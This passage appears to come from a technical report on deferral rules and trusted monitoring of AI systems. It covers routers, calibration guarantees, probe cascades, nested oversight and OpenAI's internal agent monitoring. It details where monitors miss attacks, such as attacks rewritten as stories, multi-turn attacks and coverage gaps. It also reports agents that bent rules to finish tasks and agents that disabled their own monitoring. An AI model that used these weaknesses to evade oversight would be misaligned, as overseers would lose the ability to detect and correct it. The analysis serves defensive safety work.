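When a model is that unreliable, the safest rule may be to hand over every case. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a rule that can do this automatically. Their model uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, warm enough to harm salmon. The rule assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. A gate in the rule checks how far each day's measurements are from the training data. If they are further away than 95% of the training days were, the gate treats the model's chance of error as at least one half. With these penalties, that leads to a review if the reviewer is perfect.

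On the original stretch of river, Chow's rule had a lower average loss than a rule using a learned estimate of the model's chance of error, at 0.416 per day against 0.567. The learned estimate was slightly better at ranking days by their chance of error. But when a miss counts 100 times as much as a review, the decision to defer depends on whether the chance of a miss is above or below 1%, and the estimator had only about 100 errors to learn this from.

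Yu and colleagues then moved the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The gate flagged every day at every station for review, for a loss of 1 per day. Always reviewing had the lowest loss of any policy at eight of the ten stations. Chow's rule, which uses the model's own confidence, flagged at most 36% of days at any station and never had the lowest loss.

Those results assume a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer is right only 95% of the time, the guaranteed limit on the average cost of a review rises from 1 to 6, because a 5% chance of missing a warm day can add as much as 5. In another test, each method sent exactly half the days to a reviewer with this error rate. The average cost was 1.77 with the gate, 1.78 with Chow's rule and 1.87 with no review. The gate could detect that the rivers were unfamiliar, but it helped little in choosing which days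 to review.

A gate like this would send all the medical-device requests to the firm's trusted system until the firm had labelled some of them. That is a sensible default if the trusted system can handle them, but these requests may be just as new to that system. The gate also wouldn't detect an upgrade to the capable system, because the requests would look the same as before.

### Choosing the comparison before the test

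A firm can judge whether its router is worthwhile by comparing it with a single model that handles every request, but the result depends on how the firm picks that model. Bhatti and Vaddina distinguish a hindsight baseline, the model that did least harm on the test requests, from an honest baseline, the model that did least harm on the training requests. Nobody can deploy the hindsight baseline, because choosing it requires the test results.

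Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of the training requests and 30% of the test requests, while model B does so for 15% and 12%. A firm choosing from the training results would pick A, so A is the honest baseline. B is the hindsight baseline because only the test results show it to be the better model. A router with a 20% harm rate on the test requests looks 8 points worse than B, the "best single model", but it is 10 points better than A, which the firm would have used.

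Bhatti and Vaddina measured this effect using 44 models' answers to 393 requests for harmful content in seven categories. With random splits, which draw training and test requests from the same categories, hindsight lowered the baseline's harm rate by 0.003 to 0.030, depending on the number of models in the pool. When they held out whole categories for the test, hindsight lowered the rate by 0.045 to 0.113. The table gives harm rates on held-out categories from a separate run, in which the smallest gap was 0.043.

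| Models in the pool | Hindsight baseline | Honest baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router does worse than the hindsight baseline in every row and better than the baseline without hindsight, but hardly any of its gain came from matching requests to models. It predicts how likely each model is to do harm on a request, then blends that prediction with the model's average, using weights tuned on the training data. The predictions were weak on unfamiliar categories, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 on familiar ones. Tuning therefore gave nearly all the weight to the averages, which are the same for every request, so the router picked the same model nearly every time.

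Routing by request worked for familiar kinds of harm but almost stopped for new ones. When requests were split at random, the router used several models in 59% to 100% of draws and, on average, beat even the hindsight baseline. When the held-out requests involved new kinds of harm, it used both models in only 0.5% of draws with pools of two, and never used more than one model with larger pools.

The pattern also appeared on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, where the advantage of hindsight rose from at most 0.004 under random splits to about 0.028 when the researchers held out whole groups of tasks. Even a perfect router would have lowered harm there by at most two percentage points, because one model was already nearly harmless.

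The advantage of hindsight varies a good deal. With all 44 models, it fell from 0.113 to 0.012 when the researchers used only one of the two AI judges that had labelled the answers. Three of seven safety datasets met a criterion the researchers had set in advance. On LLMRouterBench, a large existing benchmark, hindsight made no difference with the full pool of 20 models.

A firm can easily avoid the problem by naming its baseline before the test. In the earlier example, using only the capable system and using only the trusted system both gave a harm cost of 2,000, so luck would decide which looked better in any one test. The firm should also hold out entire kinds of work, such as everything involving payments, to see how the router handles unfamiliar requests.

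### When one of the systems changes

Replacing the capable system can change which rule is best, as well as where its threshold should be. Yu and colleagues repeated their river test with twelve other prediction models. The learned estimate did better than Chow's rule for six of the thirteen models, including the original. A firm that upgrades its capable system should therefore compare rules again, as well as refit the one it has.

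Most research on changes in the decision-maker that receives control is about people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. The paper's router uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. For each new case, it also receives the result of the last expert answer that somebody checked.

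In their image test, three simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. The new router was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance. On posts that might contain hate speech, the gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points. On chest X-rays, the average score on the same 0.5-to-1 scale rose from 0.79 to 0.84 in one group of patients and from 0.77 to 0.81 in another. However, the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

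Once in use, the router gets feedback on the expert's answers only for cases it hands over, and only if someone checks them. Removing this feedback lowered accuracy in the image test by at most 0.36 points. The router had learned in training how the expert's accuracy changed over a session, so it could rely mostly on how far the session had progressed. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, adding 0.58 points in one test where the expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points.

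Because an AI system doesn't tire during the morning, a learned daily pattern would be little use to the firm. The system's performance is more likely to change suddenly, after an update or when a tool it depends on stops working, so the firm would have to rely on feedback. It would get little feedback, since it hands over only 500 of every 10,000 requests. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't notice when the expert recovers.

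*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses changing conditions with a router that keeps testing its options. The router receives each case and the list of experts available at that moment. It usually picks the option with the highest score but sometimes picks at random, and it learns only whether the chosen option was right. The share of random picks falls over time, to 4.6% at the ten-thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

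The algorithm's total excess loss, compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, provably grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. With a hundred times as many cases, this bound is only about 22 times as large, so the average excess loss per case approaches zero. The cases, the available experts and their reliability can vary in any way that doesn't depend on the algorithm's random choices, but the chance that each answer is right for a given input has to stay fixed. The proof also requires scores that are linear in the input and a minimizability gap of zero, which is not guaranteed in cases like the earlier four-group example.

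Their hardest test on real data used 100,000 news articles and three simulated experts, each of whom knew two of the four topics. Although the experts' availability and the topics they knew changed over time, the router still sent most articles to experts who could classify them. The router in this test used a different update rule from the one in the proofs.

If the firm used the same schedule for its two systems, it would make about 700 random choices in the first 10,000 requests. These would send about 17 risky requests to the capable system, causing 0.03 harms on average. That may be acceptable for harms the firm can repair. For worse harms, the firm could instead randomise only ordinary requests, sending a few extra to the trusted system. This would test the trusted system without sending more risky requests to the capable one, but the firm would not learn whether the capable system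 had become safer, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Guarantees from a calibration set

Distribution-free risk control limits how often a router goes wrong without assuming any particular distribution of cases, but it does assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the limit. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) applies it to a router that chooses between a cheap model, Mixtral, and an expensive one, GPT-4. A violation is a question sent to Mixtral that Mixtral gets wrong and GPT-4 would have got right. A firm could use the same method to limit harm among the requests its capable system keeps.

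A simple classifier scores each question from its text, and questions that score above a threshold go to Mixtral. To choose the threshold, the researchers set aside 15% of the data (about 1,100 school mathematics questions and 2,100 general-knowledge questions) as a calibration set with known results for both models. For each possible threshold, they count the calibration questions above it and the violations among them, then calculate an upper limit on the true violation rate with 90% confidence. The router uses the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the target.

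Suppose the target is 30% and a threshold would send 400 calibration questions to Mixtral. With 100 violations, the observed rate is 25% and the upper limit is about 28%, so the threshold passes. With 112 violations, the threshold fails because the upper limit is about 31%, even though the observed rate of 28% is below the target. This margin protects against a calibration set that is unusually easy by chance.

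On the mathematics questions, with a target violation rate of 30%, this method sent 37% of questions to Mixtral and had a violation rate of 28.0%. The usual approach, which chooses the lowest threshold that meets the target on a validation set, sent 60% to Mixtral and missed the target with a rate of 31.7%. On the general-knowledge questions, both approaches met a target of 20%, sending 90% and 93% to Mixtral. These figures come from a single split of the data, so they don't show how often the usual approach would fail.

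The 90% confidence applies to one threshold at a time, but the search tries many. Uddin and Bauer assume that the violation rate falls as the threshold rises, which it did in more than 99% of steps in their data. They also mention a stricter search that doesn't need this assumption.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new ones could swap places without changing any probabilities. Suppose 90% of the questions sent to Mixtral are of a type with a 20% violation rate, and the other 10% are of a type with a 60% rate. The overall rate is 24%, well within the target. If the second type grows to half of these questions, the overall rate rises to 40%, although neither model has changed. The guarantee covers only the average, not each subgroup, so even before the shift, anyone who asked only the second type of question faced a 60% rate.

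Replacing a model also invalidates the calibration. With Mixtral as the cheap model, 65% of the mathematics questions were safe to send to it, but with the smaller Llama 2 7B, only 22% were.

A second example shows where the proof uses exchangeability. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) presents a method for deciding when an engineer can use a fast learned model instead of a slow simulator, for instance to check whether the peak stress in a beam is within a limit. The method puts an interval around the fast model's prediction. If the limit is 100, the engineer can accept the fast answer when the interval runs from 65 to 95, but has to run the simulator when it runs from 75 to 105.

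The researchers set the interval's width using the fast model's errors on calibration cases, scaled by a factor that the model learns for each input. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, they use the 90th smallest scaled error. If the new case is exchangeable with the other 99, its scaled error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the true value has at least a 90% chance of falling within the interval. The fast answer can be wrong without triggering a simulation only if the true value is outside the interval, which happens at most 10% of the time. If the new case is an unfamiliar kind of beam, its scaled error may be much more likely to be among the largest, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

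The method makes the intervals narrower near the limit, so it needed 14% to 75% fewer simulations than standard intervals with the same target. But the 10% is a share of all cases, so if the simulator handles 80% of them, up to half of the remaining answers could be wrong. The method also needs large calibration sets when harms are rare. It needs at least 4,999 calibration cases to keep harms to 1 in 5,000, because with fewer the interval is infinite and every case goes to the simulator.

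### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that new inputs resemble old ones. Its guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses every new input. The guarantee depends on letting the classifier abstain, which it may have to do nearly all the time on some sets of inputs.

The Rejectron algorithm needs labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled new cases. It trains an ordinary classifier, then looks for a rival classifier that gives the same answers on all the training cases but different answers on many of the new ones. Rejectron abstains on the new cases where the two disagree, because the training data are not enough to determine which is right. It repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a small share of the new cases.

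Rejectron works because the true labelling rule is one of the possible rivals. That rule agrees with the classifier on the training cases, so if the classifier were wrong about many new cases, the search would find a rival that disagreed with it on many of them. Rejectron also never abstains on a training case, so it rarely abstains on new cases from the same source.

The batch matters because new cases can look normal individually but suspicious as a group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a lung scan classifier trained before 2019. A single COVID-19 scan might look normal enough to pass, but a dense cluster of similar scans would stand out.

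With n training cases and n new ones, the share of new cases that the classifier keeps and gets wrong is, with high probability, at most about:

**√((2d / n) × log₂(2n))**

The same limit applies to the share of ordinary cases on which it abstains. In the limit, d measures how complicated the set of possible classifiers is, and it is 10 for a straight boundary through nine features. The limit is then about 17% with 10,000 cases and 2% with a million. The firm was willing to accept an excess risk of 1 in 5,000, and lowering the limit to that level would take more than 17 billion cases.

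Abstentions on new cases have no fixed limit, so if 30% of the firm's traffic were of entirely new kinds, the router might hand over all of that 30%. The firm would also have to collect requests in batches or check them after answering. The guarantee also requires the right label for each input to stay the same. If the label is whether the capable system is safe on a request, upgrading that system can change the label, so the guarantee for new requests does not extend to new systems.

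The proof also assumes that some classifier in the set is always right. If the best one is wrong on 1% of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and needless abstentions much below 10%, ignoring constants. The assumption would fail for a capable system that is sometimes safe and sometimes harmful on the same request.

### Training for the worst nearby input

An attacker can change a learned router's decision by altering its input. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) propose a defence called SARD for routers that choose between already trained systems. Ordinary training lowers the router's loss on each original training input. SARD instead lowers the worst loss among all inputs within a set distance of the original, and finds that worst case separately for each system the router might choose. The researchers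 prove that their training loss is consistent with this worst-case objective, even when the router can represent only a restricted set of functions.

SARD's defence covers changes only up to the chosen distance. For an image, the distance can be how much each pixel changes. Distance is harder to define for text, because two requests with the same meaning can share almost no words. Unlike Rejectron, which allows any change but may abstain, SARD always chooses a system. It protects only that choice, so the chosen system still has to handle the altered request safely.

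## Trusted monitors as deferral rules

A router that receives only the request has to predict what the capable system will do, whereas a monitor can score what the system actually does. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model does the scoring, and if the score is high, the firm pauses the capable system, switches to a fallback or asks a person to review the work.

The software firm could use its older model this way. That model might write a clumsy password check but still detect that the new agent's version accepts a second, hidden password. The firm would get the new agent's better code whenever the older model raised no alarm, and the older model would protect the firm even on jobs it couldn't do well itself.

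### A score, a threshold and a response

Each part of a monitoring system matches a part of a deferral rule.

| Deferral rule | Monitoring system |
|---|---|
| Estimated excess risk | The monitor's score |
| Threshold for handing over | The score that triggers an alarm |
| Deferral budget | The number of alarms the firm can afford to act on |
| Receiving system | A fallback model, a human reviewer, or nobody if the work simply stops |

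A monitor doesn't match the harm rule exactly, because it usually estimates only the capable system's risk, while the rule depends on how much riskier that system is than the one receiving the case. This makes little difference if the receiving system almost never does harm.

An alarm also has to come in time. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes a common arrangement in which AI companies use monitors to review what their own agents have already done. An alarm raised this way can trigger a handover of the agent's next actions, but not of the one it flagged. If the agent has already emailed a customer's records to a stranger, the alarm starts an investigation but comes too late to prevent the leak.

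### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 cases is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones. In a million cases, it will flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general:

**share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))**

Here p is the harm rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When harm is this rare, better detection hardly changes the share. Catching every harmful case would raise it to only 1%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 8%.

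A flagged case has a 1 in 112 risk of harm, about 90 times the average. If one harm counts as 1,000 tasks, the firm should hand over any case with a risk above 1 in 5,000, which includes every flagged case. For 10,000 cases, this loses about 20 completed tasks and avoids 0.9 harms, for a score of 8,880. The router that chose 500 requests in advance scored 8,700.

This monitor can prevent harm equivalent to losing 0.09 tasks per case, so it is worth having only if false alarms lose less than that. A response that loses more work per false alarm would change whether the monitor is worth having. The table gives the break-even rate for each response, using invented losses for the last two.

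| Response to an alarm | Tasks lost per false alarm | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Give the job to the trusted system | 0.2 | 45% |
| Refuse the job | 0.9 | 10% |
| Have an engineer check the work | 2 | 4.5% |
| Stop the agent for everyone and investigate | 500 | 0.02% |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the firm can afford any of these responses except the last, but human review takes time that the firm may not have. If it handles 10,000 cases a day and each alarm takes half an hour to check, its engineers will spend 50 hours a day on this and find, on average, less than one harm a day. An engineer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

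False alarms add up over long tasks. If a monitor checks each step and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging it, a task with 500 harmless steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

### Using a cheap monitor first

A second monitor can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and checks only the flagged cases, a million cases will produce 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the alarms will be real. The second monitor can be slow and expensive to run because it checks only 1% of cases. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if they were trained on similar data.

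The first monitor can be a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). The model produces these anyway, so a probe adds almost no expense. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since used their findings to deploy probes in its Gemini models. In their cascade, two thresholds determine what happens to each request:

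- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the cascade flags the request.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than with either monitor alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request was more accurate than Flash.

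The two monitors have different weaknesses, which probably explains much of the gain.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short, ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
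| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that a model had rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. A monitor can therefore have a weighted error of 2% and still miss a fifth of some kinds of attack. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, only about 1 in 78 of the probe's alarms would be real if 1 in 10,000 requests were a short attack.

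The advantage of the cascade is also uncertain. The confidence intervals for most settings overlap, and the researchers found the best share of cases to pass to Flash by comparing results on the test data. Passing more than that raised the error.

A probe can easily fail when conditions change, such as when prompts become very long. One probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks in such prompts, because a few harmful lines barely changed the average. The probe in the table averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the rest of the text doesn't dilute the scores of those lines. But a longer text is also more likely to produce a high score by chance. A probe that relied on maximum scores caught every attack in long prompts but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

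*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that flag conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. A firm could use such a probe to hand over a conversation before anything has gone wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model, which took vastly more compute to run. McKenzie and colleagues consider both figures too low for a monitor whose false alarms affect users directly. If an alarm only triggers a second check, the probe can use a looser threshold and catch far more high-stakes cases.

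The cascade sends a language model the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the two scores. This did better than either monitor alone across a range of computing budgets. The cascade uses the median because the probe was poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't reliably mean an even chance.

Sending the cases around the median for a second check suited the test data, half of which was high-stakes, but it would work badly for rare harms. If 1 in 10,000 cases is harmful, nearly all the cases around the median are clearly harmless, and the doubtful ones are near the top of the ranking. A firm that rechecked the middle 8% could miss every case that needed a second check.

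### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

A monitor can predict failure well and still be worse than no monitor. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation whether acting on a robot monitor's alarms was better than never intervening. It used two models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions.

The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps, then reran the task several times from each saved point. In some reruns the robot continued as before, and in others it first carried out a fixed recovery routine, such as opening its gripper and backing away. This let them compare both responses from the same moment. They made 128,340 reruns from 1,562 original attempts.

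They calculated the value of a third response, stopping and starting again, from the records of the original attempts. A reset has a cost of 1, and a typical successful attempt has a cost of 0.1. Stopping is better than never intervening if the false-alarm rate is below:

**f\* = p / (1 − p) × d × S / W**

Here p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures the monitor detects. S is the average saving from stopping a failing attempt early, and W is the average waste from stopping one that would have succeeded.

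One monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm had made no progress for a while. With the first robot model, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor caught 88% of those failures. But its alarms came at step 133 of 220 on average, so stopping a failing attempt saved only 87 steps, which reduced the cost by 0.09. A false alarm added 1.24 to the cost, because the robot had to reset and try again. Acting on the alarms would have reduced the average cost only if the false-alarm rate had been below about 1%. The rate was 7.25%, and acting on the alarms raised the average cost of a completed task by 28%.

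Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would have been only about 3% with this robot model and slightly over 2% with the other. These models usually succeeded, so there were few failures to stop, and false alarms could have interrupted many successful runs.

No monitor showed a clear benefit over never intervening in any of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set that the researchers compared. Yet five common measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, though these comparisons overlap and so are not independent tests. For the first robot model, a rule that stopped every attempt at step 168, whatever the robot was doing, did better than the no-progress monitor but slightly worse than never intervening.

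Late alarms were only part of the problem. Of the first model's 66 failures, only 14 included a saved point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding if it continued. This rose to 34 when the robot could also use the recovery routine. False alarms did much less harm when they triggered the routine instead of a reset, but the two strong models saw no clear benefit. When the researchers deliberately weakened the first model, the routine sometimes made recovery less likely. Another monitor was good at ranking attempts by their risk of failure, but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on new attempts.

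Monitoring sometimes helped when failures were more common. One monitor lowered costs in three of six tests with the weakened model, and it helped most when 34% of attempts failed.

All the failures in this study were timeouts, which waste time but do no damage. If each failure also caused damage worth one reset, and the no-progress monitor's alarms came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%. The same monitor would then be worthwhile without being any more accurate. A firm worried about back doors has much more to gain from each real alarm than the robot did, but it also has far fewer real alarms, and one that comes after the code is in use may gain it very little.

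### When the monitor is weaker than the system it watches

Monitors become less reliable as the systems they watch become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They measure ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where:

**weaker player's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))**

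A gap of 400 Elo points gives the weaker player about a 9% chance of winning. In this framework, a model's rating in an oversight game depends on its general capability, and the relationship differs between games. However, the rating doesn't change with capability among models too weak to play at all or among those that already play as well as the game allows.

In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. With a gap of 400 points in general capability between the first trusted model and the strongest system, this succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, but only 10% in a game where one model hides a back door in code and another tries to find it. Success rates were even lower when the strongest system was more capable.

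A result from a game gives a sense of the danger, though we can't treat it directly as a monitor's detection rate. If the firm's monitor caught 10% of harms, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, the firm's score would fall from 8,880 to 8,080, compared with 8,000 with no monitor.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors worked better when they could read a capable system's reasoning as well as its actions, and that systems were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be equally capable and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. This would give the developer some of the benefit of a weaker system without the usual loss of capability.

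The paper scores monitors by multiplying the share of harmful cases they catch by the share of harmless cases they pass, so random guessing scores 0.25. This measure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't account for how rare harm is. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones scores 0.89, and so does one that catches 94.4% and flags 5.6%. If 1 in 10,000 cases is harmful, the second monitor raises more than five times as many alarms.

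### OpenAI's internal monitoring

The other way to close the gap is to use a stronger monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI described using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The monitor read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. This gives up the main advantage of a trusted monitor, because if the strongest model had hidden aims, a second copy might share them and not report the first copy's misbehaviour. OpenAI also used other monitors, including older models, which reduces that risk if the older models can recognise misbehaviour.

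OpenAI had a practical reason for choosing a capable monitor. According to IT Brief Australia, the company's evidence suggested that the biggest problem was agents that tried too hard to finish a task and bent the rules to do it. A capable monitor is well suited to noticing this, but it is harder to justify as a defence against deliberate sabotage, which OpenAI had not found in its real traffic.

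The company said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The 1,000 or so moderate alerts mentioned earlier came from tens of millions of trajectories, so the false-alarm rate at that level must have been far below the 1% in the example. The count is much weaker evidence of how often agents misbehaved. If 1 in 10,000 of 20 million trajectories had been harmful, a monitor with a 90% detection rate would have raised 1,800 real alarms. The actual count is lower, so either serious misbehaviour was rarer than that or the monitor missed more of it, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

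OpenAI's main evidence about missed cases was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, according to IT Brief UK. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and employees reported the 50 most blatant. A monitor that caught only those 50 would have flagged every reported case while missing 95% of the incidents. OpenAI also tested its monitor but acknowledged that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

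Outside evaluators later found less complete coverage. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports estimates by METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, whose researchers worked inside OpenAI in July and August. They estimated that 99.2% of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, but only 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was. When their review began, the monitor didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards for their actions.

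A monitoring system can miss harmful cases at several stages, and coverage is only the first. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag made-up attacks, but not how many of those flags get through later filters to a person. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the harmful cases it sees, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them. The whole system then catches 61% of harmful cases if coverage is 94%, and 49% if coverage is 75%. GovAI wants companies to publish each of these rates, along with the delay between an attack and its detection. It also wants the made-up attacks to resemble real ones, because the rates mean little otherwise.

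OpenAI has since changed the system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes a cascade that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI checks the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, attempts to defeat it and audits of current traffic.

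Unlike alert counts, audits can reveal cases that the monitor missed, but they need to be large. If the monitor missed a harm in 1 of every 100,000 trajectories, OpenAI would have to audit about 300,000 random ones for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats coverage, the ability to detect misbehaviour and the trustworthiness of the monitor as separate claims, and recommends that independent evaluators test each one from inside the company. The separation matters because improving one can weaken another. A company that replaces an older monitor with its newest model probably improves detection, but it then needs new evidence that the monitor is trustworthy.

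### Which guarantees hold if the watched system adapts

A monitor's measured error rates describe the behaviour its developers tested, but the watched system may later behave differently because of the monitor, even without planning to. If developers train a model to avoid alarms, they can reward undetected misbehaviour as much as good behaviour. The system may also interfere with the monitor itself. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

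The false-alarm rate should stay fairly stable when the system adapts, because harmless work looks much the same as before. A limit on false alarms that the firm set with a calibration set can therefore still hold, unless the system deliberately triggers alarms. But the detection rate can fall. In the Gemini study, the probe missed 8.6% of short attacks in their original form and 42.5% after another model rewrote them as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

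The table applies the same question to the main guarantees for deferral rules.

| Guarantee | Does it hold if the capable system adapts? |
|---|---|
| A learned router is close to the best possible | No, because the cases no longer match the ones it learned from |
| A calibrated limit on missed harms | No, because harmful work can change its appearance |
| A calibrated limit on false alarms | Mostly, because harmless work changes little |
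| Rejectron's limit on errors | Yes, under its assumptions, but it may hand over nearly everything |
| Consensus sampling's limit on risk | Yes, because it depends only on the trusted model's risk |
| Simplex's guarantee of safety | Yes, if the firm can define a recoverable region |

Rejectron, the algorithm that abstains when its training data can't settle a case, suits a monitor better than a router. Its proof requires the right label for each output to stay fixed, and a monitor meets this requirement because upgrading the capable system doesn't change whether a given piece of code contains a back door. But the proof also requires that some classifier always be right, which is impossible if some back doors look exactly like honest code.

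Random review is simpler and doesn't depend on the monitor. Suppose the firm checks 1% of jobs, the system can't tell which ones, and reviewers recognise any harm they see. A system that does harm in 100 jobs has a 37% chance of never being caught. But a system that does harm once has a 99% chance of not being caught, so random review offers little protection against a single disaster.

If a kind of work could cause harm that the firm couldn't repair, the firm can assign all of it to the weaker system in advance. For example, it could assign every job that touches the live payment database. The capable system can't change this decision by behaving differently. However, the firm loses the use of the capable system on all of those jobs, most of which would have been harmless.
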